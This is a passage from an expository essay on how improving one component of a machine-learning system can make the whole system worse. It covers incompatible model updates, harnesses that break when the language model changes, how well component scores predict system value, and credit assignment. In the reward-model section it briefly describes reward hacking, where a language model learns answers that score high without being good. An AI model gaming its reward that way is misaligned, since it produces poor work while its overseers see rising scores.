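The paper gives reasons and examples but doesn't measure how often improving a component makes the whole system worse. Later researchers saw this happen in particular systems. Kästner and colleagues, for instance, retell a case in which correcting an image-captioning system's list of detected objects made a caption worse.

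### Users who know the old mistakes

A person can also be downstream of a model. Suppose a doctor uses a program that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a program that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now accept wrong predictions about patients the old program would have got right.

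The example comes from Bansal and colleagues, who studied such changes in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and in a shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They call an update compatible with a user if the new model is right wherever the user trusted the old model and it was right. Since developers rarely know what each user trusts, the researchers also defined a compatibility score that ignores users:

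compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game that tested how incompatible updates affect people. An AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. The worker could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as mislabelling every blue square. A worker who always accepted the label would make nothing on average, while one who had learned the pattern would average 3.2 cents per object by accepting only the correct labels and having the other answers computed.

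After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, the errors Marvin made after the change fell within the old pattern, for instance on small blue squares only, and the workers did better than those whose Marvin never changed. In another group, Marvin began to fail on objects that it had previously labelled correctly. These workers did worse than those whose Marvin never changed, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

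The loss could be large. Suppose all of Marvin's new errors fell on objects for which the worker trusted Marvin. A worker who kept to the old rule would accept labels for 80% of objects, right ones for 65% and wrong ones for 15%, and would earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. Until the worker noticed, earnings would be down by more than nine-tenths even though Marvin had become more accurate.

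The game was artificial, because the researchers designed it so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself. In practice, a doctor might notice a bad prediction about a patient. But incompatible updates are easy to produce. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the old classifier and 5,000 for the new. The new one was more accurate every time, but compatibility, the share of the old classifier's correct predictions that the new one also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76.

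Developers can train for compatibility. Training normally minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong a model is. Bansal and colleagues minimised

L + λ × D,

where D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets how heavily new errors count. Raising λ increased compatibility at little cost in accuracy at first, and at a growing cost later.

### New language models in old surroundings

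In many current systems, the language model is the component that changes most often. Developers surround it with prompts (written instructions), tools and control code, which together are often called a harness. They adjust the harness until it works with a particular model, and then a better model comes out.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how existing prompts did worse with newer models at Tursio, a company whose software turns questions into database searches. The prompts passed all the company's tests with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warned that the model followed instructions more closely and was less likely to infer unstated rules, and Tursio's prompts had left a lot unstated. For a question about "the last three months", for example, GPT-4.1 left out a sorting step that nobody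 had explicitly asked for.

GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely than the older model, which is usually an improvement, but this broke prompts that relied on the older model's guesses. The drop in score was small, and the starting score of 100% overstates the older model's advantage, because engineers had revised the prompts until it passed those tests. When they rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1, it also passed every test.

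A new model can also improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another, so a single score for the model can't predict both effects. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. They kept two prompts fixed and changed the model. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a prompt that asked for a grade directly, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that first rated how well the passage answered a list of questions.

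Even an update that raises the average score breaks some things that used to work. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, with 50 attempts per question for each model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on hard mathematics questions rose by 7.3 points, but while 17% of the questions got reliably better, 6% got reliably worse. All nine comparisons in the study had changes in both directions. The researchers chose tests on which the models often gave mixed results, so easier everyday tasks would probably change less.

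Some of the losses came from format. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below it when the scoring allowed small differences in layout. A person would hardly notice these differences, but they might break a program that reads the output.

The clearest recent example of entanglement comes from *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The team gave a small model, Qwen3-Coder, seven kinds of office task, including payroll audits and website management. The model completed 29.2% of the tasks with a basic harness, and 78.0% after an automatic search revised the harness around the model's failures. The team then trained the model on successful runs by a much stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This training raised success from 29.2% to 35.5% with the basic harness but lowered it from 78.0%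 to 63.1% with the tuned harness, where the model did worse on all seven kinds of task.

The model learned to use a helpful calculation recipe from the harness more often, applying it in 76.1% of runs, up from 30.8%. But the harness had suited the model's old way of working, and the model had also picked up the stronger model's way of planning without the ability to carry it out. Planning faults rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of its serious failures. In one payroll audit, it found the right answer but kept checking it until the run ended and never submitted it.

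None of this means that upgrades usually do harm. Gemini did better in the harness tuned for Qwen (93.6%) than in the basic one (84.4%), and much better than Qwen did in either. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. A prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku worked surprisingly well with most of the replacement models tested. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the share of correct answers on the company's own questions rose by about 13 percentage points. Two models failed because they couldn't reliably produce the required output format. Rewriting the prompt for one of the successful models brought no clear benefit. The test sets were small, but the result suggests that a plain prompt with a simple job depends less on its model than a closely tuned harness does.

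### Can engineers just retrain everything downstream?

If the system gets worse because downstream components fit the old upstream one, retraining them, or rewriting them if they are prompts or code, often fixes the problem. The error decomposition helps identify when this will work.

The new output has to contain what the downstream component needs. One way to be sure it does is to check that the old output can be worked out from the new one. A downstream component could then convert the new output back and carry on as before, so E_any can't rise. The accurate thermometer passes this check, because adding 2 recovers the old reading. The new invoice classifier fails it, because you can't tell from its output which cases the old one would have flagged. The downstream component also has to be flexible enough to use the new output, and the engineers need enough suitable data to train it. The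 pedestrian detectors got worse because their data were unsuitable.

When retraining does work, it removes much of the advantage of working on one component alone. Engineers can't finish training a downstream model until the models upstream of it are ready. If five models form a chain and each takes a day to train, retraining the chain after a change to the first takes five days. The engineers then have to test everything again. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that one question to a company's assistant may pass through separate prompts for a safety check, classification, rewriting, answering and formatting, and that each prompt needs to be validated again when the model changes.

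The work also recurs. Casey and colleagues say that Verint has had to replace models about once a year, across more than a dozen products. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) describes the same burden at Volvo, where a new model in an agent that tests car displays may declare a task finished too early or repeat an action. If Volvo maintains the whole harness, it has to revise the prompts and control loop for each generation of model. If it uses a supplier's general-purpose harness, the supplier does most of that work, but Volvo still maintains its own instructions and tool descriptions. Companies that make both the model and the harness have an advantage. OpenAI's servers, for example, send its coding agent Codex a separate prompt for each model. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), only a company that makes both can adjust the harness remotely on the day it releases a model.

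Engineers can't change some downstream components, which may belong to a customer or to a team that they don't know is using the output. A doctor who uses a new program can learn its weaknesses only by encountering them, and patients are harmed in the meantime.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping the old component. Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of an upstream output and moving each user to the new version once somebody has checked it. But the frozen copy gets out of date, and the company has to maintain two versions. If the model runs on another company's servers, keeping the old version may be impossible, because the provider can switch it off.

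In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied 3,933 code changes on GitHub that appeared to move programs away from retired models. After correcting for mistaken matches, Kim estimated that developers made 82% of the real moves after the model's shutdown date. Two researchers read a sample and classed 40% of the late moves as repairs to live software that had failed, and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Some failures were easy to miss, as when one program caught the error from the missing model and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

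Switching models took more work when the program was closely tailored to the old one. Programs that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, compared with 693 for programs built on a fine-tuned model, which has had extra training for a particular job. That training doesn't carry over to a new model, so developers have to repeat it.

Developers can also make the downstream component less dependent on one version of its surroundings. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) deals with the reverse of Tursio's problem. Its agent works in live-stream shopping, where staff add skills to the harness every week, so a model trained on one version soon becomes outdated. The developers therefore train the model on many altered versions of the tools, skills and prompts, so that it learns to read whichever harness it is given.

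Another option is to change the upstream component more carefully. Yu and colleagues at Salesforce returned to the Qwen model and had Gemini rewrite only the step in Qwen's plan where each failed run went wrong. Training Qwen on those corrections avoided the fall to 63.1%. Success in the tuned harness went from 78.0% to 79.7%, a gain too small for three test runs to firmly establish.

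## How well does a component's own score predict its value to the system?

Suppose a company has ten versions of a speech recogniser and wants the best one for its voice assistant. It can score each version on a speech recognition test, then run the whole assistant with each version and score the answers. If the two scores rise and fall together, the company can choose future recognisers by their own scores and skip most of the full runs.

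Researchers have made this comparison for several kinds of component. They usually report a correlation, r, which is 1 if the two scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. r² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variation and one of 0.3 for 9%. A rank correlation compares only how the two scores order the versions.

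Published correlations between a component's own score and its value to the system range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A correlation may be low because the component's test counts all errors as equally bad, because the test uses the wrong cases, or because the rest of the system already corrects the errors that the test counts.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. In *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) tested the common belief that a lower rate means better understanding. Their system answered spoken questions about air travel, using an understanding component to identify the type of request, such as a list of flights, and its details, such as the departure city.

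They changed only the recogniser's language model, keeping the understanding component and the acoustic model fixed. The ordinary version predicted each word from the two before it. The new version reused the understanding component's model of how people phrase requests, including its lists of cities and airlines.

| | Ordinary language model | New language model | Human transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
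| Word error rate | 8.2% | 12.0% | – |
| Wrong type of request | 7.9% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Errors in details | 11.6% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The new recogniser got nearly 50% more words wrong than the ordinary version, yet the system understood more. Many of the new recogniser's errors hardly affected the meaning. For example, it turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which keeps the departure city. The ordinary version turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the airline's name.

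The effect shrank with a slower, more accurate recogniser. The ordinary language model then had a word error rate of 6.0% and the new one 7.6%, but their error rates on details were almost equal, at 9.0% and 8.8%. A cruder version of the new model had a word error rate of 9.2% and did worse on details than the ordinary one. So word errors still mattered, and seemed to matter more once there were few of them. Kim, Arora and colleagues later proposed in *Semantic Distance* a different score for recognisers, because word error rate measures literal correctness and ignores meaning.

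In machine translation, a better scoring formula removed much of the mismatch between a component's score and its value to the system. Translation programs of the early 2000s learned from sentences paired with their translations, and an alignment program first had to link the words in each sentence to the matching words in its translation. Researchers judged these links by alignment error rate. Fraser and Marcu (2007) pointed out in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation* that none of the many alignment papers of the previous five years had shown that a significant drop in this rate significantly improved translation.

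To find out why, they varied only the alignment. They improved it by giving the alignment program extra text, and worsened it by splitting the text into pieces and aligning each separately. The translation program always learned from the same text, though they retuned its settings for each alignment. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On a French task, r² between alignment accuracy and BLEU was only 0.16.

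Part of the fault lay in the formula. Human annotators had marked some links as required and others as merely acceptable. Precision is the share of a program's links that are acceptable or required, and recall is the share of the required links that it finds. The formula is

alignment error rate = 1 − (acceptable or required links found + required links found) / (required links + links proposed).

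Suppose two programs try to find the same set of required links. One has a precision and a recall of 50%, so its error rate is 1 − (50 + 50)/200 = 50%. The other has a precision of 75% and a recall of 25%, so its error rate is also 1 − (75 + 25)/200 = 50%. A program could therefore get a good error rate by proposing only a few links that were almost certainly right.

Fraser and Marcu instead combined precision and recall with an adjustable weight α:

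F = 1 / (α/precision + (1 − α)/recall).

A small α makes recall count for more. With α = 0.1, the two programs score 0.50 and 0.27. On the French task, that weight raised r² from 0.16 to 0.80. With the best weight for each task, r² was 0.93 for Arabic and 0.94 for Romanian, but only 0.64 for a larger French task, a result the researchers couldn't fully explain. They chose each weight after seeing the translation scores, so these r² values somewhat overstate how well the measure predicts those scores. An engineer with a different translation program would have to find the right weight again.

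### Judging a detector by the plan it leads to

A self-driving car's object detector usually gets a score based on average precision, which counts a missed car the same wherever it is. Missing a parked car in the distance costs as much as missing one that is braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed judging each error by how much it would change the car's plan. Their method works as follows:

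1. Train a planner on recorded driving. It receives a map and the true positions of nearby objects over the past two seconds. For each moment in roughly the next four seconds, it gives a probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around it.
2. Give the planner the true objects in a new scene, and call the resulting probabilities P.
3. Give it the detector's list of objects for the same scene, and call the results Q.
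4. Measure how far Q is from P with a quantity called KL divergence, which is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all the squares. Add up the results for all the moments, then average over many scenes.

A perfect detector scores 0, because P and Q are the same.

Suppose for simplicity that the planner chooses only between driving on and stopping. With the true objects, it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The detector then reports a truck directly ahead that isn't there, and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

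0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = 1.76.

If the imaginary truck is in a car park beside the road, the probabilities might change only to 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence would be 0.002. Average precision would penalise both errors about equally.

The researchers removed five vehicles at a time from real scenes. The planner-based score got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, while the standard score for the dataset hardly changed. The researchers also made pairs of faulty detections that the two scores ranked differently, and asked online workers which one in each pair was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers chose the one that the planner-based score ranked as worse.

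The workers' answers are evidence about people's opinions of danger, since nobody drove a car with these detectors. Some of their comments also suggested that they had misunderstood the task. The planner was rough, with its most probable position 1.27 metres from the true one on average. The score also counts harmless changes of plan. If a detection error makes the planner pass a parked van on a slightly different line, the detector scores worse even if both lines are safe.

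The method also gives up some of the independence that made component tests attractive. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, warns that the results may change with the planner, so it advises engineers to verify the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner. A detector's developer would need a copy of the customer's planner, or at least one that behaves like it.

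### Driving through a recording

A score can also mislead because it averages over the wrong cases. For example, the depth model in the self-driving experiment improved on average only because it improved at short range. The problem is worse for a component that acts, because its actions determine which cases it receives.

In an open-loop test, developers run a driving model on recordings, which is fast and repeatable. The model receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path for the next few seconds, but the recording continues as the human drove, whatever the model proposed. A model that would have drifted towards the kerb never has to recover, because the next image comes from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the model's path and other traffic reacts. Here, the component is the driving model, and the system is that model together with the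 car's controls and surroundings.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for models that had taken both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the model's path and the human's. Across seven models, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between that distance and the closed-loop driving score, although its printed figures give about −0.14. A negative correlation means that models closer to the human path tended to drive better, but with seven models either figure could easily be chance. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst driving score, 37.72, while Hydra-NeXt strayed further and had the best, 65.89.

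*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that distance scores penalise every path except the human's, even though a junction or an overtaking manoeuvre often allows several good ones. A low distance doesn't prove much skill either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simple network that used only the car's own speed and acceleration, without any view of the road, matched the best models on one open-loop test.

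A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, checks what would happen if the car followed the proposed path for four seconds. Its score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

Across eight models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving performance, even though other cars in the recordings still couldn't react. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and collision avoidance alone had only 0.45, partly because every model scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

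The two rankings still disagreed about some models. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator, despite the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The researchers attribute this to excessive caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but on a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain SafeDrive's result very well, because two of the models that beat it in the simulator had made less progress on the recordings, and the version of the driving score used here counts slow driving separately.

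Eight models is also a small sample, and they differed in their sensors, size and training data. The same model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. The closed-loop test is a simulation, so even a perfect correlation with it wouldn't show how well the models drive on real roads. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence, because they can't show whether errors accumulate or the car recovers from them.

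### Reward models, judged alone and in training

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They can also use the scores to train the language model to write high-scoring answers more often. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward model has usually learned from people's preferences.

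In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model had to score the one good answer above three bad ones. The team then had 113 reward models each choose from the same 16 answers to each question, all written by a language model called Tulu. Across the reward models, the average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the test score.

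For the second, the team trained copies of Tulu with 17 different reward models. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. The table gives four of the results. The last two columns come from different sets of tasks, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built from | Score on its own test | Quality of chosen answers | Tulu after training |
|---|---|---|---|
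| Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Malik and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest test score was also the best at choosing answers, but was almost useless for training. One that scored 23 points lower worked much better for training. Training results were worse when the reward model came from a different language model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

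The test contains answers from 20 different models, but during training a reward model scores answers from only one language model, and those answers change as training continues. The language model may learn to produce answers that score high without being good, which is called reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a small reward model that encouraged longer and longer answers, while a larger one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) compared two copies of the same language model, trained in the same way but with different reward models that had similar scores on three standard tests. One copy kept improving, while the other got much worse even though the scores its reward model gave it kept rising.

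A reward model can even rank every answer correctly and still be poor at training a language model. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) by looking at the gaps between scores. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for the language model's answers. Suppose one reward model gives a good, a middling and a bad answer 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the first model's scores are so close together that they provide only a weak training signal.

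Let V be the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the language model's likely answers. The training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). If V falls to a thousandth, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would raise V, and developers often rescale scores to make reward models comparable. But a reward model may give widely different scores to one language model's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model for training one can be a poor choice for the other. Some of the proofs use a simplified language model, but experiments with real models of up to 8 billion parameters gave consistent results.

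Some errors in a reward model's scores are even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that is much more likely to write a mediocre answer than the best one. With correct scores, training may first make the mediocre answer more common and then stay near it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can avoid this delay. An error on an answer that the language model almost never writes has little effect. The paper introduces versions of the accuracy score that account for these differences between errors. They usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

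### When the rest of the system makes up for errors

Many question-answering systems use a retriever to find documents and a language model to write an answer from them. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested each of 15 retrievers in four such systems, all with the same Llama language model. They scored each retriever by how well its top 20 documents covered the facts needed for a report, with less credit for repeated facts. They scored each finished report by the share of those facts that it included with a proper citation. The correlations below use scores averaged over 19 report topics.

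| System | How it searches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | One query | 0.81 |
| GPT-Researcher | Three queries | 0.49 |
| Bullet List | Ten queries | 0.46 |
| LangGraph | Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.29 |

If a system searches only once, its report will probably omit any fact the retriever misses. LangGraph looks for gaps in what it has found and writes new queries to fill them, so it has several chances to find the same fact. The weakest retriever scored 0.349 on its own test and another scored 0.653, yet LangGraph's reports covered 49% of the facts with either one. The extra searches take time and cost money, though, and Bullet List still covered more facts than LangGraph with each of the 15 retrievers.

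A retriever can sometimes miss most of what it should find without much effect on the system's answers. *ANN Search* (2026) studies fast search methods that don't always return the passages closest to a query. Lowering the share of the closest passages found from 100% to 40% barely changed the quality of the answers on three sets of questions. The replacement passages may have contained much the same information, in which case the retriever's score understated how useful its results were. Alternatively, the language model may have already known the answers and made up for real retrieval errors.

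A later component can also discard correct output from an earlier one. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied systems that can pass only a short extract from the retrieved documents to the language model. The questions required facts from more than one document, and the extract was limited to 160 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Even when the retriever had found every necessary document, the extract omitted the answer's exact words 27% of the time. The language model answered 50% of the questions exactly right when the extract kept those words, and 11% when it didn't.

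The share of necessary documents that the retriever found explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Adding whether the extract still contained the correct answer raised this to 25.7%. The increase isn't surprising, because a language model can hardly copy an answer it never receives. Some of the answers counted as missing were also present in other words. In a separate test, Bala changed the selection step so that the extract drew on more of the necessary documents, but the extract contained the correct answer no more often and the system's answers didn't improve. A team with this problem could spend months on its retriever and gain very little. However, the limit on the extract's length was unusually tight, and a system with room for whole documents would lose far less.

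### When a component score is a usable guide

Correlations are strongest when a system uses a component in much the same way as its test does. For a reward model, picking one of 16 answers is almost the same job as picking one of four on a test, and the correlation was 0.87. If a system searches only once, even a retriever's score on a different collection of documents and questions can be informative. One such score had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of GPT-Researcher's one-query reports. In both systems, the component does its job once and its output doesn't affect its later inputs.

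In *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on Performance*, Sanders and Le analysed travel-planning calls to systems from eight research groups in 2000 and 2001. The speech recognisers' word error rate had a linear effect on other measures of performance, even though callers could repeat themselves and the systems could ask questions. Word error rate can therefore be useful when recognisers differ enough in accuracy, even though it ignores the meaning of words.

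The test also has to count the errors that affect the system's performance, and a team may need some full-system runs to find out which errors those are. Fraser and Marcu's weighting worked because they had translation scores to fit it to. Choosing a more suitable test can also make a component's score more predictive. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared how well two tests of 17 reward models predicted the performance of language models trained with them on prompts in many languages. An existing multilingual test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while a new test of cultural awareness accounted for more than 60%.

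A component's score may correlate well with the system's results and still not help in choosing between the best candidates. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu with nine decent reward models that suited it and three deliberately bad ones. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation between the reward models' test scores and Tulu's results is about 0.88 for all twelve, but about −0.26 without the three bad ones. The test scores were enough to identify a terrible reward model, but above about 50, a higher score brought no further benefit. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among the top reward models of the time.

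Comparing similar versions is safer than comparing very different ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite research from Waymo, the driverless-car company, on driving models that shared one design but differed in size and training data. The models' errors on recordings predicted their failures in simulation by a regular formula, but the relationship did not hold across different designs. A team improving its own model can therefore rely more on an open-loop score than a buyer comparing models from several suppliers.

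Even an imperfect score can save a lot of work by helping engineers choose which candidates to try in the full system. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to test a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas a closed-loop driving test takes hours for each model. A team could test a hundred reward models, discard the poor ones, and train its language model with several of the rest. The team should include some reward models built from that same language model, even if others score higher.

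## How can engineers tell which component to work on?

Suppose a team can improve only one component of its voice assistant. The components' own scores are often a poor guide to their value, so the team has to work out how much each one contributes to the assistant's successes and failures, which researchers call credit assignment.

### Three stages in a row

In the simplest case, a system has three stages and all of them must succeed. Say they succeed 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, and that their failures are independent, so a failure in one stage makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The system then succeeds

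0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 51.3%

of the time. Perfecting the first stage raises this only to 54%. Raising the third stage to 80%, which still leaves it the worst of the three, gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4%.

The third stage has more room for improvement than the first, and each point gained there is worth more. An extra percentage point on the third stage adds 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 points to the system's success rate, while an extra point on the first adds 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Raising the third stage's success rate from 60% to slightly more than 63% would improve the system as much as making the first stage perfect.

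However, the weakest stage may be weak because its job is hard. If the team can gain four points on the first stage in the time it takes to gain two on the third, it should start with the first, because that would add about 2.2 points to the system's success rate instead of 1.7.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the matching argument about speed in 1967. If a component takes up a share f of the running time and engineers make it s times as fast, the whole system becomes

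1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast, provided the components run one after another. A recogniser that takes 10% of the assistant's time can't make the assistant more than 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast, even if it becomes instantaneous. If the language model takes 60% of the time, merely doubling its speed makes the assistant 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43 times as fast. The limit for accuracy has the same form. Perfecting a stage that fails 10% of the time multiplies the success rate of the three-stage system by 1.11.

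### When failures are not independent

Real components often fail on the same inputs, as when a noisy phone line causes trouble for every stage. The system's success rate then depends on how much the failures overlap:

| | Failures never overlap | Failures are independent | Failures overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 45% | 51.3% | 60% |
| First stage perfected | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| Third stage raised to 80% | 65% | 68.4% | 80% |

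In the last column, the third stage fails on every request that either of the other stages fails on, so perfecting the first stage doesn't reduce the system's failures. The third stage is still the best one to work on in all three columns.

That can change if one stage's output affects how well a later one works. Perhaps the third stage succeeds only 60% of the time because the first stage's output, even when it counts as correct, leaves out something useful. If a perfect first stage would raise the third stage's success rate to 85%, the system would succeed 1 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time, and the first stage would be the better choice. But if the third stage relies on the first stage's usual mistakes, its success rate might fall to 50%. That drop would offset the gain from the first stage, and the system would succeed only 45% of the time. The team can't tell these cases apart by multiplying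 component scores, so it has to change a component and run the system.

### Removing a component

The easiest experiment is to remove a component and see how much worse the system gets, which engineers call ablation. Removing a component sometimes makes the system better. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested an agent built on a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five optional components: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection. The agent solved 24% of 100 school maths problems with all five components and 42% with all except planning.

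Removing a component can take away more than its main function. Liu's tool component also contained the command for submitting an answer, so the agent's poor results without it overstate the value of the tools. Ablation can also understate the value of redundant components. If two retrievers find the same documents, removing either one does no harm, even though losing both would severely damage the system's performance.

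Ablation also gives engineers little information about a component that the system can't do without. A voice assistant would fail completely if either its recogniser or its language model were removed, so ablating them wouldn't help the team decide which to improve.

### Substituting the right answer

In oracle substitution, engineers replace a component's output with the correct answer and measure how much the system improves. This takes more work than ablation because somebody usually has to supply the answers. In the air-travel study by Wang, Acero and Chelba, replacing the ordinary recogniser's output with a human transcript cut errors in details from 11.6% to 5.1%. A perfect recogniser would therefore have removed slightly more than half the errors, and removing the rest would have required work on the understanding component.

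In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues applied the method to every component of the three-model captioning system. A detector listed words for a picture, a language model turned them into candidate captions, and a ranker picked one. Online workers rated the captions for 1,000 pictures, and 57.8% were satisfactory.

Reading through the failures didn't show which component was at fault. For example, the system captioned a picture with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender", but with a fairly low confidence score of 0.57. The language model had written the implausible sentence but ranked it only 108th, and the ranker had chosen it despite the doubtful word.

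The researchers therefore had workers correct each component's output:

- **Detector:** Workers looked at the picture, added missing objects and activities to the word list and removed wrong ones.
- **Language model:** Without seeing the picture, workers marked captions that made no sense or weren't fluent, and the researchers deleted them.
- **Ranker:** Workers saw the picture with the ten top-ranked captions and chose up to three that fitted best. The most popular became the system's caption.

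After each correction, the remaining components ran as usual, and workers rated the new captions.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. But it couldn't give every picture a good caption, because for 19.2% of pictures most workers didn't find a good one among the ten. Correcting the language model added only 1.5 points. Workers deleted bad captions but didn't write better ones, so a much better language model might add more.

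Some corrections made the captions worse. One picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard, and the original caption described the bear as on top of a computer. There was no computer, so workers removed the word from the detector's list. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and added a person.

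Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%. Correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%. The language model often couldn't turn the right activity into a sensible sentence, and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office". Differences of about a point could be chance, but they suggest that the system's score with a perfect component isn't always the highest score that improving that component could achieve.

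The corrections and ratings cost $1,850 in total, far less than building three better models. However, oracle substitution measures the gain from a perfect component, which the team may not know how to build. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to imitate a component that has improved but still makes mistakes.

### Swapping in other versions

Engineers can also replace a component with a better or worse version. A better version shows the effect of an achievable improvement, but somebody has to build or buy it first. A worse version is easier to make, for example by adding noise to the component's output or training it on less data.

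In the three-stage system, making the third stage succeed five percentage points less often would lower the system's success rate by 4.3 points. Doing the same to the first stage would lower it by 2.7 points. The team could conclude that the third stage matters more without improving either one first. This assumes that a gain helps about as much as an equal loss hurts, which may not be true. For example, a recogniser may already be good enough that improving it further wouldn't help, even though making it worse would hurt.

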